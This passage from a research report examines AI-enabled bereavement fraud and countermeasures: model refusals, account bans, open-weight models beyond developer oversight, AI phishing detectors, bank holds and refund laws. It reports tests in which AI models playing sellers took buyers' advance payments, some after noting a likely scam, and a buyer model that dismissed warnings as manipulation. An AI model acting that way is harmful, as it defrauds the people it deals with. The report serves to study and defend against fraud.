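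Developers also see only their own users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it is "only one part" of the world of AI. The Chinese dating studio used several companies' models for different jobs, so no single developer could see the whole operation in its own records. Anthropic described the other models' roles and shared its findings with their developers only because its investigators had found the operator's wider system.

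Open-weight models are harder still to observe, because anyone can run them on their own computer without sending the developer any messages. People already use local models this way outside fraud. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that Chinese covert campaigns emphasise locally run Chinese models. In Mali, a contractor used Claude to help build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the account did not stop it.

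Offenders who are careful or prefer free software are therefore the least likely to appear in the developers' reports, so the mix of cases there may not match the mix of frauds overall. If someone used an open-weight model to read obituaries, then telephoned the families and asked for payment through Zelle, OpenAI would have no account to close, Barracuda no email to scan and Chainalysis no cryptocurrency to trace. The most likely record of him would be a family's complaint on an FBI form that does not classify frauds by whether they followed a recent death.

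## What AI developers can do, and how well it works

An offender who runs a language model on his own computer has no account for a developer to close. Most other users go through a company, which can refuse requests, limit what its model looks up, watch for abuse and tell others what it finds. Developers can also help people whom fraudsters contact, with tools that spot false messages or advise someone who has had a strange call. Researchers have repeatedly tested refusals and detection, but it is much less clear whether any of these measures reduces what people lose.

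### Refusing fraudulent requests

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with crime. Heiding and Lermen reported that these refusals were unreliable and varied between models in 2025 tests. OpenAI's account is more favourable. Scripps News reported that Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, said its models refused once offenders' requests became "clearly malicious". Both accounts can be right, because most of what fraudsters ask for isn't clearly malicious. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that most of scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT were fairly simple tasks such as translation.

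In November 2026 Squire tested ten current models on this kind of ambiguous request, using the simulated furniture sales described earlier. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused to play the seller in all 120 of its conversations. Another model broke off to warn the buyer in nearly half of its conversations, and the other eight stayed in the role almost every time. Across all ten, 61% of conversations ended with the buyer paying in advance.

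Refusals were only part of what protected the buyers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused or gave a warning in seven of its 120 conversations, agreed in 88 that the buyer didn't have to pay until the furniture arrived, and took money in the other 25. A tester who counted only refusals would rate it about the same as two models that took money in 78 and 90 conversations. Squire therefore argues that tests should score what happens to the other person's money.

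Recognising the fraud helped but did not reliably prevent it. When a model's written reasoning mentioned a possible scam but the model kept selling, the buyer paid in 48% of conversations, compared with 85% when the reasoning showed no suspicion.

The same model played both seller and buyer, so it is hard to tell whether a scam succeeded because the seller was pushy or because the buyer was gullible. The experiment also included no honest sellers, so a model that refuses every such sale may be very good at spotting fraud, or it may refuse many people who really have a patio set to give away.

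The concession over payment suggests a default that could suit funerals. When asked to write a demand for payment, a model could always add that the family should confirm the bill by ringing the number on their contract. An honest funeral director would lose nothing. An offender who reads the text before sending it can delete the line, so the default would mainly hinder offenders who leave the whole conversation to software.

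### Why intent rarely shows in one text

A fraudster's condolence note can read the same as a mourner's, and a fake funeral invoice can carry the same name, date and sum as a real one. Heiding and Lermen note more generally that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form. A model that refused all requests to write such messages would stop a few impostors, but it would also refuse every funeral director, church secretary and relative who asked for help with one.

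People often can't tell from the text alone whether a message is a scam, either. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 real messages and sorted them into scams, clean messages and uncertain ones. They marked 802 (29%) as uncertain because even an expert would have needed information outside the text, such as the sender's address. In a security company's set of nearly 60,000 messages, 33% were uncertain.

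The researchers collected some of their messages by paying online workers for screenshots of legitimate ones. They classed 279 of the 857 screenshots they received as scams. Some workers may have sent anything to collect the fee, but others may have thought the scams were genuine.

Intent is easier to see in how someone uses a model over time than in a single request. A funeral director who uses a chatbot writes for one firm, mostly about deaths in one area. Someone who asks for invoices from forty funeral homes in a week either supplies software to the trade or is an impostor, and a developer could find out which. This method would miss a fraudster who asks for one polite script and then uses it in phone calls for a month, because one request shows no pattern.

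### Limits on research about private individuals

A developer could also restrict what its model will find out about people who aren't public figures. The models that Heiding and colleagues used in 2024 never refused to research an individual.

For ordinary spear phishing, limiting AI research on targets could reduce an offender's profit more than refusing to write the emails. When the team did the work by hand, finding the facts took about 23 minutes per person and writing the email about 10. In the profit formula set out earlier, with a wage of $2.25 an hour, an offender who used AI for everything made $1.63 per target. He would make about $1.25 if he had to write the emails himself and about $0.75 if he had to do the research himself. Doing the research would also limit him to about 100 people in a 40-hour week, compared with 2,400 if AI did everything.

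Limits on a model's research into targets would do less to prevent bereavement fraud than other targeted fraud, because the family has already published the facts. An offender who has the obituary loses almost nothing if the model won't search for more. In the Braunschweig trial, likewise, emails based on short profiles got at least as many clicks as emails based on long ones. Research limits would therefore protect a new widow less than they would protect an engineer whose details have to be gathered from an employer's web page and a list of publications.

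Restrictions on looking up strangers would also get in the way of honest people. Genealogists, heir-hunting firms and reporters do it for a living, and a widow who wonders whether the man writing to her is real has good reason to look him up. A cap on the number of private people one account can research would not affect her, because she is asking about one man. It would still restrict heir-hunting firms, but they could apply for an exemption, much as firms apply for access to the American death records.

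BIFOLD recommends that people and organisations make it harder to link public information to a person. To help with this, Heiding and colleagues suggest a tool that would show people their digital footprint and pick out the details that help an attacker but are of no use to the person. In an obituary, these would probably include the full birth date and the mother's maiden name, but not the children's names or the place of the funeral, which mourners need. Removing the birth date and maiden name makes identity fraud in the dead person's name harder, but does little to prevent false funeral bills, which depend on the details that remain.

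### Watching accounts and sharing what they show

Monitoring an account can provide evidence of fraud that a single text lacks. A scam centre that OpenAI banned in 2025, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to write its fraudulent material, draft staff announcements, keep its financial records, and assign desks and dormitory places. Some of its operators asked about the penalties for online scams. None of these requests is a crime, but together they make a scam compound fairly easy to recognise.

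OpenAI says that large scam centres very often try to restart after a ban and change some of their behaviour to avoid detection. *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (Bîzgă, August 2026) reports that the company closed another group of accounts, which it linked to romance scams, investment fraud and people posing as police. The number of accounts closed doesn't show how quickly a network replaces them, or whether people lost less money in the meantime.

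OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimates that people send ChatGPT about 15 million messages a month to check for scams. Elsewhere, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT for these checks up to three times as often as scammers use it. If both estimates count messages, scammers send roughly five million or more a month, including messages from accounts that OpenAI later closed.

Each developer sees only part of a fraud. According to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), the people behind several accounts that OpenAI banned in February used its chatbot alongside other tools, including social media. Sharing findings is therefore useful, and OpenAI says that it and Meta have each passed on information that led to further investigation and bans. After WhatsApp, which Meta owns, removed one network's false investment groups, the operators drafted messages telling their targets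 that a competitor had reported the groups unfairly. Companies may therefore need to explain a ban to the people who were talking to the banned account, before the offender gives them a false explanation.

There is less public evidence about developers sharing information with banks. The developer may see the script and the account to which victims are told to send money, while the bank sees the payment. In principle, a bank that knew the account was suspect could hold the transfer before the money left. By the earlier calculation, stopping half of all payments would also cut the offender's profit per target by about half. But a developer that passed on customers' conversations whenever something looked odd would expose many innocent people, including bereaved ones, so sharing a short list of suspect payment accounts is easier to justify than sharing transcripts.

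The case for telling the police is strongest where the accounts suggest forced labour, because closing an account does not help the people who were made to type the messages. Bîzgă writes that OpenAI's investigation found signs of human trafficking inside some of the compounds.

All this monitoring is voluntary and differs from one company to another. Heiding and Lermen propose making it a legal duty, with civil liability for losses that inadequate safeguards cause. This would bring careless companies closer to the standard of careful ones. It might also lead companies to refuse more honest requests, since they would be liable for fraud losses but are unlikely to be sued by, for example, a funeral director who can't get help with an invoice. The duty would have no effect on models that people run themselves.

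### Offenders whom developers can't see

The largest field trial of personalized phishing used models that BIFOLD described as "simple, locally run" to write the messages to the Braunschweig employees. It used no commercial chatbot, so no refusal, research limit or account ban by OpenAI or Anthropic would have affected it.

Offenders who avoid the developers' services also lose little quality, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The American trial in which AI emails matched those of human experts used closed models from 2024, so the best open models have probably passed that level.

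The best open models are large, however, which gives companies some control over their use. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, needed 120 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor to run one open model, and more than 200 gigabytes across two processors to run another. Few lone fraudsters own such machines. Most people who use large open models rent them from hosting companies, as Squire did, and those companies could monitor accounts and close them, as OpenAI does. Companies cannot monitor or cut off people who run small models on an ordinary graphics card of their own.

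Two of the closed models took the buyer's money in most of their conversations, so Squire is a little generous in describing the closed models as refusing or selling honestly, in contrast to the most willing open-weight ones. The bigger practical difference is that a developer can soon correct a closed model but can't change the copies of an open one that other people already have.

Provider controls therefore raise costs for only some offenders, and perhaps not by much. Suppose an offender has to spend 20 extra hours setting up a local model. At the engineer's wage that Heiding and colleagues assumed, this adds $1,240 to the cost of building the system, so he needs about 760 more targets to break even, on top of the original 9,900. The extra work won't stop someone who has already decided to build such a system, but it may stop a person who would have asked a chatbot on impulse and would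 never install anything.

Scam networks have kept using ChatGPT despite repeated bans, although free alternatives exist. The alternatives may be less convenient than they look, in which case the bans do hinder the networks, or opening a new account may be so easy that the bans hardly matter. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing how long banned networks take to return.

### Detecting phishing emails

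Recipients can also use developers' models to detect phishing emails, whatever model the offender used. Heiding and colleagues gave two leading models of 2024 381 emails and asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 for each, counting 50 or more as a detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o detected only 15% of the 51 AI-written emails that the team had sent to real people.

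The 97.25% is the share of the 363 phishing emails that Claude caught, though the article's abstract presents it as accuracy across all 381 emails. Claude missed about ten, all everyday phishing emails, some possibly from 2007. It caught every AI-written email and every email written by human experts. When asked for its reasons, it often cited the sender's address and other details about the sender, so it was not judging the writing alone.

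Only 18 of the 381 emails were genuine, which is too few to measure false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of genuine emails would still make no mistakes on 18 of them about one time in 20. The true false alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 15%, so this test can't show whether the filter is excellent or useless.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026), published in March 2026, reports a much larger test of 11 models, each given ten system prompts and 2,000 invented emails, half phishing and half in the style of genuine mail. The best combinations of model and prompt detected up to 93.7% of the phishing, with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%.

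The table applies these rates to someone who receives 1,000 emails in a month, of which 10 are phishing. The 1% share is an assumption for illustration.

| Detector | Phishing caught, of 10 | Genuine emails flagged, of 990 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as measured | 10 | 0 | All |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if the false-alarm rate is 15% | 10 | About 150 | 1 in 16 |
| GPT-4o, at its rate for AI emails to real people | 1 or 2 | 110 | 1 in 75 |
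| Litvak's best instructions | 9 | 38 | 1 in 5 |

At 150 false alarms a month, or five a day, most people would stop reading the warnings. Even the 3.8% rate means more than one false alarm a day, and four-fifths of all alarms would be wrong. Lu and Butler note that working spam filters usually keep both kinds of error below 1%. In this inbox, that would mean up to ten false alarms a month, about as many as the real alarms. If only one email in 1,000 were phishing, the number of false alarms would barely change and nearly all the alarms would be wrong.

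Bereaved people would probably see more false alarms than this, because Litvak's genuine emails were unusually easy to recognise. They never used urgent language or asked anyone to verify anything, and 98.4% of them linked to the sender's own website. False alarms rose sharply on genuine emails that linked elsewhere. A real funeral home, insurer or probate lawyer may send a bill with a deadline and a link to another company's payment page, to a person it has never emailed before. A filter that flagged all such emails would hide ones that a widow needs, in the weeks when missing one would harm her most.

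Litvak also found that the choice of model mattered less than one would expect. One model missed under 1% of phishing emails with cautious instructions and 97% with instructions that favoured efficiency. Only four of the 110 combinations of model and instructions remained attractive after a penalty for false alarms. A company that adds a language model to its email service can't assume that the model will perform as well there as it did in somebody else's test.

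Offenders also adapt their emails, which tests with fixed sets of emails don't measure. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, found that six recent models caught every phishing email from older public collections, but four of them did much worse on emails adapted to get past them. Litvak concludes that a filter needs facts from outside the message, such as the web address's registration date. For a funeral bill, the most important fact is whether the family owes the money, which the funeral home already knows.

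### Warning someone during a conversation

Many frauds that affect bereaved people unfold over several messages, and a tool that reads the messages as they arrive could step in before the fraudster asks for money. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Detection* with 300 invented conversations between a renter and someone offering a home, 240 of them fraudulent. At each stage the model could let the renter continue, advise a check, give a warning or tell the renter to stop.

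Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened before the risky request in 96.3% of the fraudulent conversations and raised one false alarm in the 60 honest ones. GPT-4o intervened in 55% and raised 12 false alarms. Two small open models did worst. One never intervened, and the other intervened in 24% of the fraudulent conversations and 32% of the honest ones.

The small models' poor results matter because a tool that reads private messages should ideally run on the user's own phone, so that nobody else sees the messages. Both small models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better. With one false alarm in 60, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. The offenders followed a fixed script that did not respond to the warnings, and nobody measured whether real renters would heed them.

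Xu and colleagues sorted the frauds by which of four claims was false. The same four checks fit a funeral bill.

| Check | In the rental conversations | For a funeral bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Does this person work for the landlord or agent? | Does the caller work for the funeral home? |
| What they control | Do they have the right to let this property? | Is that funeral home handling this funeral? |
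| Proof | Can the renter confirm it independently? | Does the funeral home confirm the debt on a number the family already had? |
| Payment route | Is this the official way to pay? | Is this how the contract says to pay? |

Even the best model was weak on the second check. It intervened in 51 of the 60 cases where a contact had no right to let the property, but identified the right problem in only 16. This would matter little for a bereaved family, since they can answer all four questions with one call to the funeral home.

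A warning can also fail when an AI model receives it. In Squire's test, one of the models playing the buyer reasoned in 35 conversations that a warning was an attempt to manipulate it. Someone who lets an AI assistant handle the post after a death would need it to pass such warnings on instead of judging them.

### Chatbots as scam checkers

Many people already paste suspicious messages into a chatbot to check whether they are scams. OpenAI reports 15 million such checks a month. In a survey of 1,034 American adults that OpenAI quotes, 36% had used AI to help spot a scam, but the figure was only 16% among older people, who are the most likely to be widowed.

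Lu and Butler asked GPT-5 and several open models, in the plain words an ordinary user might choose, whether each of 175,430 message exchanges was a scam. All were scams that people had posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Models missed as many as 18.8% of them. One model trained specially to detect fraud labeled 60.2% of ordinary conversations as scams. GPT-5 gave no verdict on nearly 4% of the scams, which a worried person could mistake for reassurance.

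The models mostly caught fake parcel and road-toll notices, which follow a template and contain a link. They did much worse on romance scams and texts supposedly sent to a wrong number, whose early messages may be merely friendly. These conversational scams are also the frauds most likely to cost a widowed person an inheritance. Reddit reports of them roughly doubled every year, though part of the increase may be due to people reporting more.

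A chatbot that answers "scam" or "not scam" therefore serves bereaved people badly, because the text of a message often isn't enough to tell. It wasn't enough for the researchers who marked 802 messages uncertain. The models in the 2024 tests by Heiding and colleagues already gave more useful advice, such as checking the request through a second channel. For a funeral bill, that advice is right whether or not the bill is genuine. If it is genuine, the funeral home only has to take a short call. The chatbot can give this advice even if it can't detect scams.

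If a caller accuses a widow's late husband of cheating on his taxes, she may be too ashamed to tell her children, but she might ask a chatbot. The chatbot could help by telling her that impostors are known to make this accusation, that she should pay nothing during the call, and that she can contact the tax authority herself. If she asks about a new online friend, it could ask whether he has mentioned money or investments and suggest that she show the messages to someone she trusts.

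A chatbot's main advantage over other guardians against fraud is that people can consult it at any hour. Jennifer Lothspeich's impostor called in the middle of the night, when few people could have rung the mortuary or a daughter to check, though she saw through the story without help. Lisa Ann Motto had no doubts until her son overheard the call, so until then she had no reason to consult a scam checker. The request also came by telephone, which left her no message to paste into one.

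To reach people who don't ask about fraud, a chatbot would have to bring it up first. When someone asks for help with an obituary, a eulogy or a letter telling a pension fund about a death, the chatbot could finish the task and add two sentences, saying that impostors read death notices and that the family should confirm any demand for money with the funeral home before paying. This requires no detection or monitoring, and it works equally well whether the offender uses an open-weight model or only a telephone. Some people would find the reminder intrusive. A developer could test that by asking bereaved volunteers which wording they would have wanted, which avoids the ethical problems of sending them a false bill as a test.

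## What platforms, banks, funeral firms and record offices can do

A chatbot can remind only the people who ask it for help, while funeral homes, phone companies and banks deal with nearly every bereaved family.

The table shows which term or terms of the earlier profit formula each measure changes. For phone calls, the click rate is the share of people who start talking.

| Measure | When it acts | What it changes for the offender |
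|---|---|---|
| Shorter notices, contact details that are harder to find | Before contact | More research time, lower click rate |
| Delayed death records | Before contact | Lower payoff from a dead person's identity |
| Call blocking, checks on sender names, removal of false accounts | At contact | Lower click rate |
| Holds, payee checks, trusted contacts | At payment | Lower conversion rate |
| Limits on a first payment to someone new | At payment | Lower payoff |
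| Refunds to victims | After payment | Nothing directly, but banks gain a reason to stop payments |
| Warnings from funeral homes and registrars | At the event | Lower click and conversion rates |

### Before contact: notices and records

AARP advises families writing an obituary to leave out the dead person's date and place of birth, middle name, maiden name, mother's maiden name and home address. That makes identity fraud harder, but a false funeral bill relies on other facts. The Ohio Attorney General's *Obituary pirates target personal info on deceased* warns that an invoice is more convincing when it gives the right funeral home and service date. Mourners need the date, and they often read the notice on the funeral home's own website.

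A family could publish a brief notice of the death and the service, then a full obituary naming the children and grandchildren a month later. By then the family would normally have paid the funeral home and would more quickly recognise a second bill as false. But old friends who read the first notice might not know whom to write to, and many families want to honour the person at once. Neither AARP nor the Ohio attorney general offers evidence that shorter notices lead to fewer scam calls.

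The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Obituary Scam* gives milder advice, which also covers birth announcements. It says families can still publish an obituary but should think about what they include and be wary of people who contact them afterwards. AARP's *When Grief Becomes a Target* suggests asking the rest of the family whether they know any "long-lost" relative who appears.

An obituary usually gives a widow's name but not her phone number or email address, so the offender has to find those elsewhere. Making her name and number harder to connect, as BIFOLD recommends for personal information in general, could do more against a false bill than shortening the notice. In the Braunschweig trial, 10.4% of employees with public information clicked on an AI-tailored email and 5.9% on a generic one. If removing public details had lowered the first rate to the second, clicks would have fallen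 by 43%. The same cut in the middle case of the profit formula would reduce the profit from using AI from $1.63 to about $0.89 per target.

This measure could achieve little more than that. Few people can remove all the information about themselves, because employers, clubs and relatives publish it too, and a recent widow has more urgent things to do.

Record offices can do little about impostors, because impostors learn of the death from the death notice. Delaying official records for longer would therefore hardly change the click rate.

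Record offices can do more about identity fraud if they treat institutions and the public differently. Banks, pension funds and insurers should learn of a death at once, while the public index could give only the year of birth for people who are alive or died recently. Genealogists would lose little by waiting for the full date. Heirs may need it to recognise a relative, so an office that withholds it needs a quick way to answer their enquiries.

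### At contact: calls, texts and accounts

Some impostors make the funeral home's own number appear on the family's phone. Fox News reported that when an impostor called the Alabama widow, her son showed the funeral director that the call seemed to come from the Rainsville Funeral Home, where they were all standing. Jennifer Lothspeich hung up on a similar call, phoned her mortuary and reached its real after-hours line. Lisa Ann Motto called her caller back, and her son overheard her talking to the fraudster again.

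Faking a number changes only what the recipient's screen displays, so anyone who dials the funeral home's real number will reach the funeral home. Motto presumably used a number the caller controlled. Jessica Koth of the National Funeral Directors Association therefore advises families to look the number up rather than press redial.

Phone companies can check whether a caller is entitled to use the number shown on the screen, and block or label the call if not. A working check would have stopped the calls to Lothspeich and the Alabama family. It wouldn't stop a scammer who calls from his own phone and claims to work for the funeral home.

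Australian phone companies blocked about 109.9 million scam calls, or about four per resident, and 41.1 million scam texts in the last three months of 2025, according to the Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026). Nobody knows how many calls got through, so these figures can't show whether people received fewer scam calls or lost less money. The government also announced a register of sender names, starting on 1 July 2026, to make it harder for scammers to send texts under a company's brand. A small funeral home that texts from an ordinary mobile phone would probably gain little from it.

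In autumn 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed a ban on SIM boxes, devices that make overseas calls look local. PYMNTS's *Congress Wants to Unplug the Scam Call Factory* (2026) describes them as a way to reach victims on an industrial scale, so a ban would matter more for mass calling than for a few well-chosen calls to grieving families.

Social media seems to matter more for the slow frauds. For *Exposed to Scams* (2019), DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. Of those contacted by phone, 39% responded in some way and 11% lost money, compared with 91% and 53% of those who met the scam on social media. The social media group had only 70 people, and many of the losses in the survey came from online shopping, so the gap partly reflects the kind of fraud. Still, it suggests that removing a false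 account early may prevent more losses per contact than blocking a phone call.

Speed matters most when a platform closes fake accounts. On the Chinese dating apps described earlier, at least 25,000 users talked with fake profiles within two weeks. Platforms could publish how many people had replied to fake accounts before the platform closed them. This would be a much better measure than the number of accounts closed, which is the same whether the platform closed them on the first day or the fourteenth.

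Governments have begun to give platforms a financial reason to remove fraud quickly. Under the European Union's planned payment rules, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it will have to compensate banks that refunded the victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Britain relies on its Online Safety Act, whose duties on fraudulent advertising may not take effect until 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025). Britain's Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use, according to its *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

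### At payment: flags, holds and checks

Zelle and Apple Pay both flagged Motto's transfers, and neither payment went through. But an offender whose payment is blocked can ask for it through another service. If each of three services independently stops 70% of such payments, an offender who tries all three will still succeed with about two victims in three. Each service could truthfully report that it stops most fraud, even though the three together protect only about a third of victims.

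The flags did give Motto's son time to overhear. A hold works partly by giving someone who could step in more time to notice, so it helps a person in a busy house more than a widow who lives alone.

DeLiema and colleagues' survey contains rare figures on what happens when an organisation tries to stop a payment to a fraudster. A fifth of the people who had responded to a fraudster said that a bank, shop or other organisation had tried to stop the payment, and 51% of these people avoided losing money. About 57% of everyone who had responded to a fraudster avoided a loss, but the two groups aren't comparable, since a bank teller usually meets people who have already decided to pay. The survey can't show whether the interventions saved about half of these people, because nearly all would otherwise have paid, or none, because half would have changed their minds anyway.

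Banks have an advantage over payment apps because families tell them about the death. FedPayments Improvement advises banks to respond by watching the account more closely, delaying unusual payments and passing the customer to a specialist trained in scams. A bank's bereavement team, which handles dead customers' accounts, could explain these measures when the family reports the death.

The bank could also ask a widowed customer for a new trusted contact, meaning someone it may ring if a payment looks wrong. Married customers presumably often name their husband or wife, so after a death the only contact on file may be the person who died.

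Bereaved people pay undertakers, lawyers and stonemasons whom they have never paid before. If one such payment in 200 were fraudulent, a bank that held them all would delay 199 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. It would do better to ask the customer whether somebody phoned to request the payment, and hold it only if the answer is yes.

A payee check causes less delay. Before sending the money, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. A family that thinks it is paying a funeral home would learn that the account belongs to somebody else. An impostor can explain the mismatch, for example by saying that it is the owner's personal account, so the check is stronger if the bank refuses the payment instead of only showing a warning. The planned European rules require refusal. Banks already have to check names for instant transfers in euros,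 according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*.

### Refunds: the British results

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer. The customer's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse to refund customers who were careless, for instance by ignoring its warnings.

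Neither exception applies if a customer was vulnerable in a way that materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The regulator's definition covers people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. A woman who paid a false funeral bill the week after her husband died would have a good case for being considered vulnerable.

The offender keeps the money when a victim is refunded, so the rules can cut fraud only if banks respond by stopping more payments and closing more of the accounts that receive them. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, tested whether this happened, using data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of the market. In an APP ("authorised push payment") scam, the victim makes the transfer. In the first year the average monthly value of these frauds was 21% lower than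 in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

The number of fraudulent payments fell less, from about 40,000 a month to about 35,000, so the average payment must have shrunk by about a tenth. In spring and summer 2025 the number rose again, mostly among smaller frauds. That would fit offenders now finding small sums worth pursuing, though the evaluation couldn't identify a cause.

The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. It relied partly on the finding that fraud rates fell most at the firms where they had been highest, and where the rules changed incentives most. This is suggestive, but firms with unusually high rates in one year tend to have lower rates the next, even without a change in the law. Firms also told the evaluators that the rules were an important reason for their new controls. This is better evidence, although some firms would not admit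 that they needed the rules to act.

The evaluation is least informative about the frauds that cost widowed people most. It counted frauds by the date they happened, using data collected in December 2025. Someone who began sending money to a false suitor early that year may not have realised it was a fraud by then. False funeral bills usually come to light within days, so the figures should capture them much better, but Frontier Economics doesn't report them separately.

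Frontier Economics found that the share of lost money refunded to customers rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that 88%, or £316 million, was refunded in the 18 months to March 2026, but its percentage excludes claims that banks rejected as outside the rules. Nearly a third of the 438,300 claims were not reimbursable. The rules exclude some payments, including those made abroad, to cryptocurrency exchanges and between a customer's own accounts. A bereaved customer's chance of a refund also depends on the bank. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94%, though some of that gap comes from how firms keep their records.

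There is little sign that refunds make customers careless, as critics fear. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. But only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rules, and people can't become careless because of a protection they have never heard of, so this may change as more people learn about the rules.

The costs are close to the benefits. Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a gain of £17–29 million. Frontier Economics then allowed for frauds not yet reported, worth another £18 million in prevented losses, and for a £39 million rise in frauds involving payments abroad, in case the rules had shifted fraud to those payments. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects a net benefit, because it thinks fraud would otherwise have grown, partly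 through AI.

If the 21% fall came entirely from lower takings per target, the AI campaign in the profit formula would need about 12,700 targets to break even instead of 9,900. This would discourage some newcomers but have little effect on an established gang.

The regulator plans to consult on the remaining gaps in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

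### Australia, the European Union and the United States

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act took effect in February 2025 but, as HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) explains, bound no company until the government designated the industries it covers. The government chose banks, phone companies and digital platforms in May 2026, and most of their duties begin on 31 March 2027, so the law has no results yet. The 494,732 scams reported in 2024 caused losses of A$2.03 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

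Unlike the British approach, the Australian one makes phone companies and platforms responsible as well as banks. Some people interviewed for the British evaluation wanted the same, because much of the fraud starts online or by phone. Companies that break the Australian rules face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation* reports that, before the new duties take effect, the regulator has already won a A$35 million penalty against a bank for failings in scam prevention.

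The government also proposes automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, roughly US$2,000. That would cover the $1,500 "security deposit" that some callers demand, but not the $5,000 that Motto's caller wanted.

European Union governments approved the new payment rules by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026, but the Parliament still has to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, and some of the payee checks will follow six months later (Arthur Cox, 2026, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*). The rules will therefore not apply until at least autumn 2028. The new refund right for impersonation applies only when the fraudster poses as the customer's bank or payment company. A family that paid a false undertaker would instead have to argue that its bank lacked proper fraud controls.

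If Motto's transfer had gone through, she would probably have had no right to a refund, because she sent it herself. American law protects consumers against unauthorized transfers, but Rust (2026) calls the protection for scam victims "at best thin" in *Statement for the Record*. In 2024, Democrats proposed a bill to extend refunds to people tricked into paying (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2024).

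Republicans on the same committee prefer to give banks more power to hold money. Their July 2026 plan would not make banks cover losses from payments that customers authorised, according to Pape's *GOP fraud plan* (2026). In the plan, they endorsed the STOP Payments Fraud Act, the law firm Orrick (2026) reports. That bill would let a bank delay access to deposited cheques and incoming wires that it reasonably suspects, for up to 60 days, according to FindKnowDo's *Bill Would Permit Banks to Hold Funds From Suspected Fraudulent Deposits*. The bill could help a family that wired money for a false bill, if the receiving bank became suspicious in time. As described, it wouldn't cover payments through the apps that Motto's caller asked for.

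The committee had advanced a package of payment-fraud bills on 30 June (PYMNTS, *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills*, 2026). In November, Senator Katie Britt proposed a bill to create a national office against financial fraud (Schoeff, *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud*, 2026). The refund proposal may also return, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and PYMNTS expects Elizabeth Warren, who led the Senate version of the 2024 bill with Richard Blumenthal, to chair the Senate banking committee (*Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks*, 2026).

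| Place | Position in early December 2026 | Refund for a family that pays a false funeral bill |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | In force since October 2024 | Usually, if the family sent a bank transfer within the UK |
| Australia | Most duties begin in March 2027 | Proposed automatic refund below A$3,000 |
| European Union | Awaiting the Parliament's vote | Only if the bank failed in its own duties |
| United States | Proposals in Congress | Generally none, if the family sent the money itself |

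### Halving clicks or halving payoffs

Suppose that better labels on false calls and messages halve the click rate, and that a low limit on first payments to a new payee halves the payoff. The table applies each measure separately to the middle-case AI campaign with 1,000 targets. It adds the cost of 15 minutes of follow-up per respondent, as assumed in the earlier calculation, at $2.25 an hour.

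| Per 1,000 targets | No measure | Clicks halved | Payoffs halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who respond | 538 | 269 | 538 |
| People who pay | 12.6 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Average loss | $136 | $136 | $68 |
| Total taken | $1,719 | $860 | $860 |
| Hours of follow-up | 135 | 67 | 135 |
| Offender's profit | $1,330 | $620 | $470 |

Both measures save the public $860, but halving the payoff hurts the offender more because he still has to talk to 538 people. If software handles those conversations at almost no cost, he earns about the same either way. As language models take over the follow-up, defenders therefore lose one advantage of measures that act late.

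Halving clicks is better for families than limiting payments. It halves the number of victims and also spares about 263 people who would have lost nothing from having the conversation. A payment limit doesn't prevent the distress of a widow who spends an hour believing that her husband's funeral is about to be cancelled.

The effects of the measures also multiply. With both in place, the offender takes $430 and keeps about $190, a seventh of his original profit. But none of the measures described here has been shown to halve anything. The closest is the 43% fall in clicks that Braunschweig employees might have achieved by removing all their public details. The best-tested payment measure is the British rules, with a fall of 21%.

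### Warnings while the risk is new

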